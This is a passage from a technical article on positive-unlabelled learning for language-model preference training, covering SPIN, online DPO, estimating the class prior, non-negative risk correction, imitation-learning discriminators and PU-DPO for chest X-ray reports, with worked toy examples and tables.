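| 5 | 0.248, 0.752 | 0.240, 0.760 |
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.333, 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.386, 0.614 |
| 0.1 | almost 1, almost 0 | 0.469, 0.531 |

As β falls below 1, the two columns move away from the SFT solution in opposite directions. Fresh negatives prevent the extrapolation because a response that becomes too common also appears more often as a negative. But the negatives must be resampled at nearly every update. If a developer fully minimized the loss on one batch of negatives before sampling the next, the model would overshoot at β = 0.1, as SPIN does.

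Regularized versions of SPIN fall between SPIN and Pan and colleagues' set-up. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) adds a KL penalty towards the base model and shows that this is equivalent to using a geometric mixture of the previous model and the base model as the reference. If the previous model has weight k in that mixture and also supplies the negatives, the same algebra gives a resting point with λ = β(1 − k). Setting k = 1 gives SPIN, where λ is zero and the result is p+, and setting k = 0 gives Pan and colleagues' set-up.

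Pan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They prove that, when β is small, the gradient of their online loss is approximately that of

(β/2)[SFT loss + (β/2) KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

The proof replaces the DPO weight σ(r_l − r_w), where r_w and r_l are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, with its linear approximation ½ + (r_l − r_w)/4. The constant ½ gives SFT in the chosen half of the DPO gradient, and in the rejected half it averages to zero because the negatives are the model's own outputs. Among the remaining terms, the product of r_l and the gradient of the rejected response's log-probability averages to β times the gradient of KL(π ‖ π_ref).

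The approximation leaves out another term, which lowers the weight on a demonstration by a quarter of the amount by which its implicit reward exceeds the average for the model's own outputs. That average is β KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is β times the moving reference point in KTO. The omitted term is of the same order in β as the KL penalty that the theorem keeps. In the toy case at β = 0.1, SFT gives A a probability of 0.5, SFT with the penalty gives 0.484, and the exact resting point is 0.469, so the penalty accounts for only about half of the difference between SFT and the exact result. The linear approximation also fails for long responses whose log-ratios grow large. For example, when r_w is 2 above r_l, the approximate weight is zero and the true weight is 0.119.

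Pan and colleagues tested this on Tülu 3 8B after its SFT stage. For each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, they used a reward model to pick the best of five responses. They then either continued SFT on those responses or ran online DPO with them as the chosen responses. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 12.7% to 35.8% with SFT and to 37.6% with online DPO. On the smaller Open Assistant 2 data set, the win rates were 18.7% and 19.0%, respectively.

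Pan and colleagues call the two methods nearly identical. Online DPO scored higher in nine of the ten comparisons across both data sets and five benchmarks, so it plausibly has a small real advantage, but imitation alone accounts for 23.1 of the 24.9 points gained on AlpacaEval 2 with UltraFeedback. This fits their separate finding that the quality of the chosen responses matters more than that of the rejected ones. It also helps interpret SPIN's results. Chen and colleagues' extra epoch of SFT repeated data the model had already learned from, while Pan and colleagues' SFT used new, carefully selected responses. Self-generated negatives seem to help most when the model has little left to learn from ordinary imitation.

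### Good outputs among the negatives

All these methods label a response by its source, so they treat a demonstration as better than the model's own answer whether or not it is. In the toy case, half of the reference model's outputs are A or B, both of which also appear among the desired samples. If a model solves a mathematics problem correctly 70% of the time, seven in ten of its negatives for that problem are correct solutions. Comparing them with a correct demonstration can teach only differences such as wording, length or method.

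At β = 1 this does no harm in principle, as long as the desired samples cover everything the developer wants. B makes up 40% of the negatives but still ends at a probability of 0.5, because it makes up 50% of the desired samples. With frozen negatives and β = 0.5, B drops to 0.2, half its probability under the reference model, only because that model already produced it often.

C fares worse if it is a good response that no demonstrator wrote. The desired-only loss lowered C's probability only through normalization and whatever the network generalized from A and B. Here C is an explicit negative in half of the comparisons, so training can also teach the network to avoid similar responses to other prompts. The methods also cannot detect when an answer is better than the demonstration. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of demonstrations limits how well SPIN can perform.

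In one example from Chen and colleagues' paper, a question about how people commute in Southampton, the original model gave exact percentages that were probably invented, while the demonstration began with a disclaimer that it had no current data. After one round, the model gave a similar disclaimer and no percentages. In another example, about economic growth in the town of Horsham, the demonstration again disclaimed any current data and gave no figures. After three rounds, the model also began with a disclaimer, but then quoted precise growth forecasts from a report it attributed to the consultancy PwC. The disclaimer is an easy way to tell the demonstrations from the model's earlier answers, and the model had learned it without consistently learning to withhold figures.

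As training brings the model close to p+, most of its responses become acceptable, but the next round still marks them all as rejected. Freshly sampled negatives reduce this effect because their average gradient is zero when they are weighted equally, but a developer who reuses a stored batch for several epochs loses that protection. PU learning corrects for the acceptable outputs by subtracting their estimated contribution from the negative term. This requires the class prior α, the share of the reference model's outputs that are acceptable.

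## What desired and unlabelled samples can identify

Without a further assumption, a developer cannot determine the class prior, α, from desired samples and reference-model outputs, however many they collect. But they can use this data to determine which of two responses to a prompt is more likely to be acceptable.

### From the mixture to a probability of acceptance

For a single prompt, the reference model's outputs are a mixture:

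π_ref = α p+ + (1 − α) p−.

The part of π_ref(y) that comes from acceptable outputs is α p+(y). By Bayes' rule, the probability that response y is acceptable is therefore

P(desired|y) = α p+(y)/π_ref(y).

The developer can compute π_ref(y) from the model and estimate p+(y) from the desired samples. The estimate of p+ is right only if every acceptable output had the same chance of being included in those samples. This is the SCAR ("selected completely at random") assumption, and it often fails in practice. Even when it holds, α remains unknown.

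In the toy case, the ratio p+/π_ref is 5 for A and 1.25 for B, so their probabilities of being acceptable are 5α and 1.25α, and C's is zero. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, α is at most 0.2. Every smaller value fits the data equally well.

| α | P(desired) for A | P(desired) for B | P(desired) for C | p− for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0, 0.375, 0.625 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.056, 0.389, 0.556 |
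| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.092, 0.398, 0.510 |

*Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) gives the general argument. Counting some of the acceptable outputs as undesired lowers α and changes p−, but leaves the mixture the same. Because there are no samples from p−, even an infinite amount of data can't rule out this alternative, or the extreme case of α = 0, where every output is undesired.

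In all three rows, A ranks above B and B above C, and A is four times as likely as B to be acceptable. The rows differ in the reviewers' standard, with A accepted every time at α = 0.2 but only one time in ten at α = 0.02.

Probabilities between 0 and 1 make sense if reviewers disagree or if the same reviewer's verdict varies. If reviewers always agreed, every acceptable response would have the same ratio p+/π_ref, 1/α. A and B have different ratios, so under SCAR reviewers can accept B at most a quarter of the time. A developer who is sure that both are always acceptable has to conclude that the desired samples over-represent A.

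### What a ranking is good for

Dividing the mixture identity by p+ shows why the ranking does not depend on α:

π_ref/p+ = α + (1 − α) p−/p+.

If α is below 1, sorting responses by π_ref/p+ gives the same order as sorting them by p−/p+, even though nobody can observe p−. Blanchard and colleagues use this to build filters. Among all filters that keep a given share of desired responses, the one that passes the fewest reference-model outputs also passes the fewest undesired responses. If a filter in the toy case must keep at least half of the desired responses, the best one passes A alone.

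The order becomes harder to learn as the reference model improves, because fewer of its outputs are undesired. The guarantee for such a filter multiplies its error on the mixture by 1/(1 − α), which is 1.25 at α = 0.2 and 10 at α = 0.9.

A few wrong labels do not change the order. In *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) prove that the ranking stays the same when two sets of examples each contain some of the other class at random, provided the two contaminated shares add up to less than 1. If α is 0.2 and a tenth of the toy case's desired samples are mislabelled undesired responses, the ratios for A, B and C are 4.5, 1.22 and 0.125, in the same order as before. However, the upper limit on α rises to 0.222.

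The developer can measure a filter's recall, the share of desired responses it keeps, by running it on the desired samples. But Bekker and Davis point out that the same data do not give its precision, the share of passed responses that are acceptable. For a filter that passes A and B, precision is 40% if α = 0.2 and 20% if α = 0.1. The developer can still calculate precision times recall, divided by α, because this equals recall squared, divided by the share of outputs that pass. The result is 2.5 for the filter that passes only A and 2 for the one that passes A and B. The developer can compare filters on this score without knowing α, because the same unknown factor applies to both.

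Desired and unlabelled samples can also be used to compare whole rankings. Rankings are usually scored by AUC, the probability that a random acceptable response ranks above a random unacceptable one, with ties counting half. In *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compute a substitute score by replacing the unacceptable responses with unlabelled ones. They prove that a ranking with a higher expected substitute score also has a higher true AUC. The order A, B, C has a substitute score of 0.825. Its true AUC is 0.906 if α is 0.2 and 0.861 if α is 0.1.

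Deciding whether to pass a single response does require α. A developer who wants to pass only responses that are more likely acceptable than not should pass A if α is above 0.1 and block everything if it is below 0.1.

### One stream of outputs or two separate samples

How the data arrived affects what they reveal about α. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, study the single-training-set scenario, which fits heart reactions on chatbot messages. Let c be the chance that an acceptable response gets a label. Under SCAR, c is the same for all of them, so

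P(label|y) = c P(desired|y).

A classifier that predicts labels therefore ranks responses correctly, and dividing its output by c would give the probability of acceptance.

Suppose users see 1,000 outputs of the toy reference model and leave hearts on 10 of the 100 As, 10 of the 400 Bs and none of the Cs. The total, 2% of outputs, estimates αc. We would expect the same hearts if a fifth of the outputs were acceptable and users rewarded a tenth of those, or if a tenth were acceptable and users rewarded a fifth of those. But c cannot exceed 1, so α is at least 0.02, and the earlier limit still caps it at 0.2.

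The case-control scenario, which fits demonstrations, does not have this lower limit. The developer decides how many demonstrations to buy, so their number cannot be used to estimate how often the model succeeds.

Elkan and Noto go further and state that α can be estimated in the single-training-set scenario. Their preferred method takes c to be the average predicted label rate among the labelled responses. For the hearts, that average is 0.0625, which implies that α is 0.32 and that A is acceptable with probability 1.6, which is impossible. The method assumes that every labelled response is of a kind that is always acceptable, but B is not always acceptable. According to Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, this method is correct only when the two classes do not overlap, even with infinite data. Elkan and Noto also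 consider using the highest predicted rate as c, which gives 0.1 for the hearts and puts α at 0.2, the top of its possible range.

A developer can also change α by accident. If the labelled responses leave the stream and only the rest serve as unlabelled data, the share of acceptable responses among the rest is

(1 − c)α/(1 − cα).

With α = 0.2 and labels on half of the acceptable outputs, this share is 0.111. Wang and colleagues' benchmark found that researchers commonly test PU methods on data of this kind, including methods designed for separately drawn samples, and that the latter perform significantly worse than they would on the data they were designed for. Anyone training a language model can avoid the problem by sampling fresh outputs from the reference model.

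### When the class prior is identifiable

Fixing α requires an assumption about the undesired responses. The standard one is irreducibility, which means that p− is not itself a mixture containing p+. Only the top row of the toy table meets this condition. In the middle row, p− is a mixture of one-ninth p+ and eight-ninths the top row's p−. Irreducibility selects the largest α that the data allow, which is the smallest value of π_ref/p+ among the desired responses. Blanchard, Lee and Scott prove that exactly one decomposition satisfies irreducibility whenever p+ and π_ref differ.

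For a language model, irreducibility is a strong assumption about reviewers. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, show that the highest acceptance probability of any response equals α divided by the largest value of α consistent with the data. Irreducibility therefore holds only if reviewers are certain to accept some responses, or if acceptance probabilities come arbitrarily close to 1. Bekker and Davis list stronger assumptions that imply irreducibility. One is that some recognizable region contains only positives, and the strongest is that positives and negatives never overlap.

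A mathematics problem with a single right answer plausibly has such a region, since every response that reaches that answer by valid steps is acceptable. α then equals the share of the model's outputs that fall in the region divided by the share of the desired samples that do. But a developer who can recognize these responses can usually recognize wrong ones too, and so has a source of negative examples.

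Irreducibility is much less plausible for advice, humour or political questions, where perhaps no response satisfies everyone. Zhu and colleagues describe the same problem in marketing, where a company uses the characteristics of past buyers to estimate what share of a new population will buy. No set of recorded characteristics makes a purchase certain, so methods that assume irreducibility overestimate the share. In the toy case, if reviewers accept A only 60% of the time, the true α is 0.12. Assuming irreducibility gives 0.2, which makes every estimated acceptance probability two-thirds too high.

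A judgement of a single response could replace the assumption. If the developer knows how often reviewers accept some response y₀ that occurs among the desired samples, rearranging Bayes' rule gives

α = P(desired|y₀) π_ref(y₀)/p+(y₀).

If we knew that reviewers accept B one time in eight, we could calculate α as 0.125 × 0.4/0.5 = 0.1. Zhu and colleagues prove a more general version for regions of responses, and show that even a loose upper limit on acceptance in a region never worsens the estimate and can improve it. Finding B's acceptance rate takes only a little more information, but that information consists of negative judgements, since somebody has to record the seven rejections for each acceptance.

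*Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* identifies α without irreducibility by assuming that certain features of the responses are independent within each class. Suppose that citing a source is unrelated to length among acceptable responses, and also among unacceptable ones. Any correlation between the two features in the model's full output must then come from mixing the classes, and its size depends on α. Such independence seems unlikely to hold exactly in ordinary text, but the paper also provides tests for it.

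*DEDPUL* (2019) more cautiously estimates the upper limit itself and acknowledges that the true share may be lower.

### The class prior inside DPO

The same unknown appears in the derivation of DPO. Take log P(desired|y) as the reward and set β = 1. DPO's normalizing constant is then

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(log P(desired|y)) = Σ π_ref(y|x) P(desired|y) = α(x).

The last sum averages the acceptance probability over the reference model's outputs, which gives the share of acceptable outputs. Each prompt has its own class prior, hence the notation α(x). The equality depends on β. With β = 0.5 and the same reward, the toy case at α = 0.2 has Z = 0.125.

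With β = 1, the best model is p+, and its implicit reward is

log(p+(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) = log P(desired|y) − log α(x).

This comes to 1.609 for A and 0.223 for B. The true rewards are 0 and −1.386 if α is 0.2, but −0.693 and −2.079 if α is 0.1. The gap is 1.386 in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people prefer A to B with probability 0.8. In a DPO pair, both rewards contain the same α(x), which cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

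Pairs do not reveal α either. Under this model, a million comparisons between A and B would be equally consistent with a reviewer who always accepts A and one who accepts it half the time. However, the pairwise loss can be used without knowing α. The desired-only loss applies σ directly to the implicit reward, which gives A a score of 0.833 under the model p+, whatever α is. As a probability of acceptance, this score is too low at α = 0.2 and too high at α = 0.1.

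Some training goals don't require knowing α. With the logarithmic reward, multiplying all the acceptance probabilities by the same factor leaves the best model unchanged. If the reward is the acceptance probability itself, α matters. At β = 0.5, the best model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.389, 0.347 and 0.263 if α is 0.2, but 0.211, 0.400 and 0.389 if α is 0.1. Halving α changes the best model in the same way as doubling β, so a developer who doesn't know α also doesn't know how strongly the penalty will constrain the model.

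Comparisons between prompts fail for the same reason. Suppose the reference model answers a second, easier prompt acceptably 90% of the time, and reviewers always accept response D to it. D's ratio is 1/0.9, so its implicit reward is 0.105. B's is 0.223, more than twice as high, although reviewers accept B at most a quarter of the time. An implicit reward compares a response's acceptance rate with the model's average rate on the same prompt. A developer who kept the highest-scoring responses across a data set would therefore favour prompts on which the model usually fails.

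Kobayashi and colleagues handle a comparable problem in chest X-ray reports by giving each type of finding its own class prior. The original reports omitted 43.8% of enlarged hearts and 11.3% of pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs). But among X-rays whose reports did not mention an effusion, 19.8% showed one, compared with 7.2% for enlarged hearts. The chance that an unmentioned condition is present depends on how common the condition is as well as how often reports omit it, so a single α for all findings would be wrong for at least one of them.

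The class prior depends on the model as well as the prompt. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, treat a robot's own attempts as an unlabelled mixture because more of them succeed as training proceeds. The desired distribution can change too. In the earlier filtering example, SFT raised α from 0.2 to 0.625 and made A and B equally likely, so the new model's accepted outputs would be 80% A and 20% B. If the developer compares the new outputs with the old desired samples, which are half A and half B, both responses have a ratio of 1 and the comparison no longer distinguishes them. If reviewers selected the desired samples from the reference model's outputs, the developer has to compare them with that model's outputs.

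### What finite samples leave open

So far we have assumed that p+ is known exactly, and C's absence from it meant that C was unacceptable. In a finite sample, a missing response may be unacceptable or may not have been drawn.

A response's absence from the desired samples is stronger evidence against it when the reference model writes that response often. Suppose α is 0.2 and reviewers always accept response E, which the model writes 1% of the time. E then makes up 5% of acceptable outputs, and a set of 20 desired samples will lack it with probability 0.95^20 = 0.36, so its absence is weak evidence that reviewers reject it. The model writes C half the time. If reviewers accepted even a tenth of those outputs, C would make up a quarter of the acceptable ones, and a set of 20 desired samples would lack it with probability 0.75^20 = 0.003.

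Almost every real response is more like E, but far rarer. A 200-token response with a reference probability of e^−200 will be missing from any data set, so evidence about it has to come from similar responses. This requires an assumption that Bekker and Davis call smoothness, that similar examples have similar probabilities of being positive. The assumption is risky for text, where a correct calculation and a wrong one can differ by a single digit.

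Finite samples can still put an upper limit on α. The novelty-detection analysis by Blanchard and colleagues shows that, for any filter, α is at most

(share of reference outputs that pass)/(share of desired responses that pass).

A filter that passes only A again gives 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, while one that passes A and B gives 0.5. With real samples, both shares need a margin for sampling error. Suppose the developer chose the A-only filter in advance, and 10% of outputs and 50% of desired samples pass it. With 100 samples of each kind, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such error, puts α below 0.59 with 90% confidence. With 10,000 of each, it puts α below 0.23.

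Blanchard, Lee and Scott prove that when the set of possible responses is infinite, no useful lower confidence limit on α exists without further assumptions about the distributions. Assuming irreducibility is not enough, because undesired responses can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from desired ones. A developer can therefore use this kind of evidence to show that some outputs differ from the desired samples, but not that any given share of outputs is acceptable.

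How quickly estimates of α improve also depends on assumptions. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that under irreducibility alone, an estimate can converge to the true value arbitrarily slowly. Scott (2015), in *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation*, obtained a definite rate by adding what Ramaswamy and colleagues call the anchor set condition. It requires a set of responses that never occur among the undesired ones and that make up at least some fixed share of the desired ones. The error then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the smaller sample's size, so halving the error takes four times as much data.

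## Estimating the class prior and correcting the loss

A developer who knows the class prior, α, can train a classifier without samples of unacceptable responses, because the desired samples and the outputs are enough to compute the loss that labelled negatives would have given.

### Replacing the missing negatives

Suppose a classifier gives each response a score t, and σ(t) is its estimate of the probability that the response is acceptable. The usual loss is −log σ(t) for an acceptable response and −log σ(−t) for an unacceptable one. Its average over the reference model's outputs is

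α E₊[−log σ(t)] + (1 − α) E₋[−log σ(−t)],

where E₊ is an average over p+ and E₋ an average over p−. Nobody has samples from p−, but (1 − α)p− equals π_ref − α p+, so

(1 − α) E₋[−log σ(−t)] = E_ref[−log σ(−t)] − α E₊[−log σ(−t)].

The first term on the right treats every output as unacceptable, and the second removes the contribution of the acceptable outputs. In the toy case with α = 0.2, a classifier that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.237 when every output is treated as unacceptable. Acceptable outputs contribute 0.098, and subtracting this leaves 0.139, exactly what samples from p− would have given.

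The whole loss is now

α E₊[−log σ(t)] − α E₊[−log σ(−t)] + E_ref[−log σ(−t)].

This is the unbiased PU risk, called unbiased because its average over random samples equals the true loss. Since log σ(t) − log σ(−t) = t, the first two terms combine into −α E₊[t]. Setting the derivative to zero for each response gives σ(t) = α p+(y)/π_ref(y), the acceptance probability derived earlier. With α = 0.1, this probability is 0.5 for A and 0.125 for B. Without the subtracted term, the values would be 0.333 and 0.111.

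Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, trace the method to two papers by du Plessis and colleagues. The first, from 2014, covers losses for which a response's loss as a positive and its loss as a negative add up to 1. For these, the correction treats all outputs as negatives and gives the desired samples a weight of 2α. KTO's loss has this property, so a developer who used reference outputs as KTO's undesired samples could correct for the good outputs among them by changing only the weights. The second, from 2015, covers losses in general and shows that the corrected loss stays convex when the difference between the two losses is −t, as it is for the logistic loss in DPO and BCO.

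### When the estimate falls below zero

The true loss on negatives cannot fall below zero, but an estimate of it from finite samples can. If a demonstration never appears among the sampled outputs, as is almost certain for a long response, it contributes only −αt/n₊ to the estimated loss, where n₊ is the number of desired samples. A network flexible enough to memorize the demonstration can lower this term without limit by raising t, without learning anything about other responses.

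Kiryo and colleagues demonstrated the problem on handwritten digits. They trained a PU classifier on 100 even digits as positives and 59,900 unlabelled digits, and compared it with an ordinary classifier trained on 100 positives and 50 negatives. Their network had hundreds of times more parameters than the ordinary classifier had training examples. The unbiased risk on the PU training data kept falling and went negative. On test data, the PU classifier was at first better than the ordinary one but ended up worse.

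Their remedy is to stop the estimated loss on negatives at zero:

α E₊[−log σ(t)] + max(0, E_ref[−log σ(−t)] − α E₊[−log σ(−t)]).

During training, they compute the second part for each small batch. If it falls below zero, or below a small negative tolerance, the next update raises it instead of minimizing the loss. On the digits, this non-negative version ended with the lowest test loss of the three methods. The floor makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but for a fixed classifier that makes some errors on negatives, this bias shrinks exponentially as the sample sizes grow.

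The floor does not protect against a wrong α. In the toy case, α cannot exceed 0.2. If a developer sets it to 0.3, the coefficient on A's loss as a negative is 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05, so the unbiased loss has no minimum even with infinite data. The floor stops the loss from diverging, but the loss can then reach zero with a classifier that rates both A and B as certainly acceptable. A very high score for A cancels the penalty for accepting B, and could also cancel the penalty for accepting C. Underestimating α harms an unrestricted classifier less because it leaves the ranking intact.

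*A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) replaces the cut-off at zero with a different stabilizing term, which it describes as robust to moderate errors in α.

### Best-bin estimation

The data do not determine α, so every estimator needs an extra assumption. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, assume that a classifier can find a group of examples that are all positive. Their method, best-bin estimation, has four steps.

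1. Train a classifier to tell desired samples from unlabelled ones, and use it to score a held-out set of each.
2. For every possible threshold, find the share of unlabelled examples and the share of desired samples that score above it.
3. Divide the first share by the second. Apart from sampling error, this is the upper limit on α that any filter gives, and it equals α if no negatives score above the threshold.
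4. Choose the threshold at which the ratio plus a margin for sampling error is smallest, and report the ratio there.

The margin keeps the method from choosing a tiny group whose ratio is low by luck. Suppose that in the toy case a developer has 100 held-out samples of each kind, the observed shares equal the true ones, and the margins are set for 90% confidence. The group containing only A has a ratio of 0.2 and a margin of 0.54, totaling 0.74. The group with A and B has a ratio of 0.5 and a margin of 0.27, totaling 0.77. The method chooses the first and reports 0.2. With 50 samples of each kind, the totals are 0.97 and 0.88, so it chooses the second and reports 0.5.

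If the top group contains only positives, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the smaller sample's size. If it also contains negatives, the estimate stays too high no matter how much data the developer collects, as with other methods that assume irreducibility.

*Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) describes another remedy for overestimation, which du Plessis and colleagues proposed. The remedy rules out any α that would imply an acceptance probability above 1. This excludes an α of 0.3 in the toy case, but not 0.2 when the true value is 0.1.

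Garg and colleagues also train their classifier without subtracting a loss. In each pass through the data, they set aside the fraction α of unlabelled examples that look most like positives and treat the rest as negatives. With α = 0.2 in the toy case, this would set aside all the As and a quarter of the Bs. Alternating between this training and best-bin estimation improved both the classifier and the estimate of α on image and text data.

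### When unlabelled data beat labelled negatives

PU learning can do better than learning from positives and labelled negatives, because unlabelled examples are often much more plentiful. Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, derive an upper bound on the error of each method. The PU bound is lower exactly when

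α/√n₊ + 1/√n_u < (1 − α)/√n₋,

where n₊, n_u and n₋ are the numbers of positive, unlabelled and negative examples.

A developer can draw as many outputs from the reference model as computing time allows. With unlimited outputs, the condition becomes n₋/n₊ < ((1 − α)/α)². If the reference model succeeds 20% of the time, 1,000 desired samples give the lower of the two bounds unless the developer has at least 16,000 labelled negatives. If it succeeds 80% of the time, about 60 negatives are enough to reverse this. With only 10,000 outputs, the number of negatives needed at a 20% success rate falls to about 2,400.

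The desired samples matter more in PU learning because they also help to estimate the loss on negatives, and as α rises, PU learning must subtract a larger part of the outputs' loss. Labelled negatives are therefore most valuable when the model is already good. The theorem compares upper bounds, so the actual errors could rank the other way, although Niu and colleagues report that their experiments agreed well with it. The theorem also assumes that α is known. If α is wrong, adding more outputs makes the loss estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

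### Benchmarks and theory since 2025

Wang and colleagues built the first benchmark for comparing the many PU methods. They found that no algorithm was best on every data set or measure, and that some early, simple ones still performed well. They also found that many published methods use a validation set with labelled negatives to choose settings or decide when to stop training. A developer without negatives may not be able to reproduce those results.

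As replacements, they recommend the substitute AUC described earlier and an estimate of accuracy from positive and unlabelled data. The accuracy estimate requires α, so an error in α can affect the choice of a classifier as well as its training. They also correct the loss for data in which the labelled positives have been taken out of the stream, as when a developer separates messages with heart reactions from the rest. If each acceptable message had a chance c of getting a heart, the loss is

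α E₊[−log σ(t)] − (1 − c)α E₊[−log σ(−t)] + (1 − cα) E_rest[−log σ(−t)],

where E_rest is an average over the messages without hearts. The subtracted term is smaller than before because some of the acceptable messages have already left the mixture.

α is unnecessary if some rule the learner can represent separates good from bad perfectly. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) restates a theorem from 2002 for this case. Among all rules that accept every desired sample, the learner picks the one that accepts the fewest unlabelled examples. For an error of at most ε, the number of examples it needs grows roughly as (1/ε) log(1/ε), multiplied by a measure of how complex the rules are. In the toy case, this method would accept A and B and reject C, which is correct only if reviewers always accept B.

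Theorists have also studied learning from positive examples with no unlabelled data. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) concerns a version of this problem that, according to its title, the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle.

### Imitation discriminators

Robotics researchers were already using the corrected loss for reward learning in 2019. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the robot's, and its output becomes the robot's reward. Like SPIN, GAIL treats all of the learner's behaviour as negative. As the robot improves, the discriminator has to rely on irrelevant details such as lighting to tell the two apart.

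Xu and Denil treated the robot's attempts as unlabelled and used the non-negative loss, which changed the discriminator's task from recognizing the expert to recognizing success. On a simulated lifting task, their robot nearly matched the expert and outperformed a heavily regularized version of GAIL. It also did much better on a harder stacking task, though it fell short of optimal performance. During the lifting task, GAIL's discriminator increasingly rejected held-out expert demonstrations, while the PU discriminator continued to accept them.

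They set α by trying several values. A low α made the discriminator classify nearly everything as failure, and a high α made it classify nearly everything as success. A value of 0.5 worked best for lifting, and they kept it fixed throughout training even though the true share of successes rises. By the end, the discriminator accepted about half of the robot's stored attempts. The loss pushes the discriminator towards accepting a share α, so this acceptance rate is weak evidence that half of the attempts had succeeded.

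Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, learned a reward from stored robot episodes alone. They set α to 0.5 in every experiment, although only about a quarter of the episodes in their manipulation tasks succeeded. Their method still earned 20% to 100% more reward than direct imitation. The table gives average returns on two of the four tasks.

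| Reward used for training | Sliding | Stacking a banana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for demonstrations, 0 for everything else | 58 | 208 |
| Learned, with all other episodes as negatives | 173 | 232 |
| Learned, with the PU correction | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

Learning a reward model accounts for more of the improvement on sliding than the PU correction does. A different method without PU learning, which stops the discriminator from using the uninformative first moments of an episode, scored 224 on that task. The wrong α may have done little harm because the robot needs the reward mainly to tell better actions from worse ones, and an error in α can leave the ranking of actions unchanged.

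The later paper *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2023) set α to 0.2 by hand, and its results were not sensitive to the choice. In most of the experiments, the PU loss only helped to pick out clearly bad episodes, which then served as negatives for an ordinary classifier. Picking out these episodes again depends mostly on how they are ranked.

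Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, also used PU learning to correct the verdicts of language models that act as judges. Verdicts that people have confirmed are the positives, and the unchecked ones are the mixture. The method matches a chosen fraction of the unchecked verdicts to the confirmed ones and reverses those that match poorly. Its theoretical guarantee holds only if that fraction is no larger than α.

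### Findings that radiology reports leave out

PU-DPO, Kobayashi and colleagues' method for writing chest X-ray reports, is the fullest test of the correction inside DPO. Their radiologist study found that the original reports omitted 38.2% of cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, in addition to the enlarged hearts and effusions described earlier. A model trained on these reports also learns to omit findings.

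To build the training pairs, they sampled a report from the reference model and had another language model edit it into two versions, one that mentions a particular finding and one that doesn't. If the radiologist's original report mentions the finding, the first version is the preferred one. If it doesn't, the X-ray is unlabelled. Let z be the implicit reward of the version with the finding minus that of the version without it. The corrected loss is

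α E₊[−log σ(z)] − α E₊[−log σ(−z)] + E_all[−log σ(−z)],

where E₊ is an average over X-rays whose reports mention the finding and E_all an average over all X-rays. Here α is the share of X-rays on which the finding is present. In training, they used the non-negative version.

In their worked example, a batch of 64 X-rays includes 32 with a labelled finding and about six with a hidden one. The hidden findings push the model towards omission with a weight of 0.09, while the labelled ones push it towards mentioning the finding with a weight of 0.15. This leaves a net weight of 0.06 in favour of mentioning it. Complete labels would give the same result.

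For a controlled test, Kobayashi and colleagues took X-rays with confirmed labels, half of them positive, and deleted up to 30% of the positive mentions at random. They gave PU-DPO the true α of 0.5. The table shows sensitivity, the share of findings that the trained model reports. Dr-DPO is an existing variant of DPO designed for unreliable preference labels.

| Mentions deleted | Effusion, DPO | Effusion, Dr-DPO | Effusion, PU-DPO | Enlarged heart, DPO | Enlarged heart, PU-DPO |
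|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

PU-DPO's sensitivity to effusions stayed near 0.76, and its specificity (the share of X-rays without an effusion on which the model reports none) stayed near 0.95. DPO's sensitivity was lower but did not fall steadily, perhaps because each result comes from a single training run. The model's sensitivity before this training was 0.74, so the correction mainly kept sensitivity to effusions from falling.

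They also tried wrong values of α with 20% of the effusion mentions deleted.

| Training | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| PU-DPO, α = 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| PU-DPO, α = 0.5 (true value) | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| PU-DPO, α = 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

The formula explains why the first two rows match. When 20% of the mentions are missing from a data set that is half positive, 40% of the X-rays have a labelled finding. With α = 0.4, the subtracted term cancels what those X-rays contribute to the last term, leaving ordinary DPO. At α = 0, the loss would only favour leaving the finding out, although Kobayashi and colleagues write that it approaches DPO as α approaches zero.

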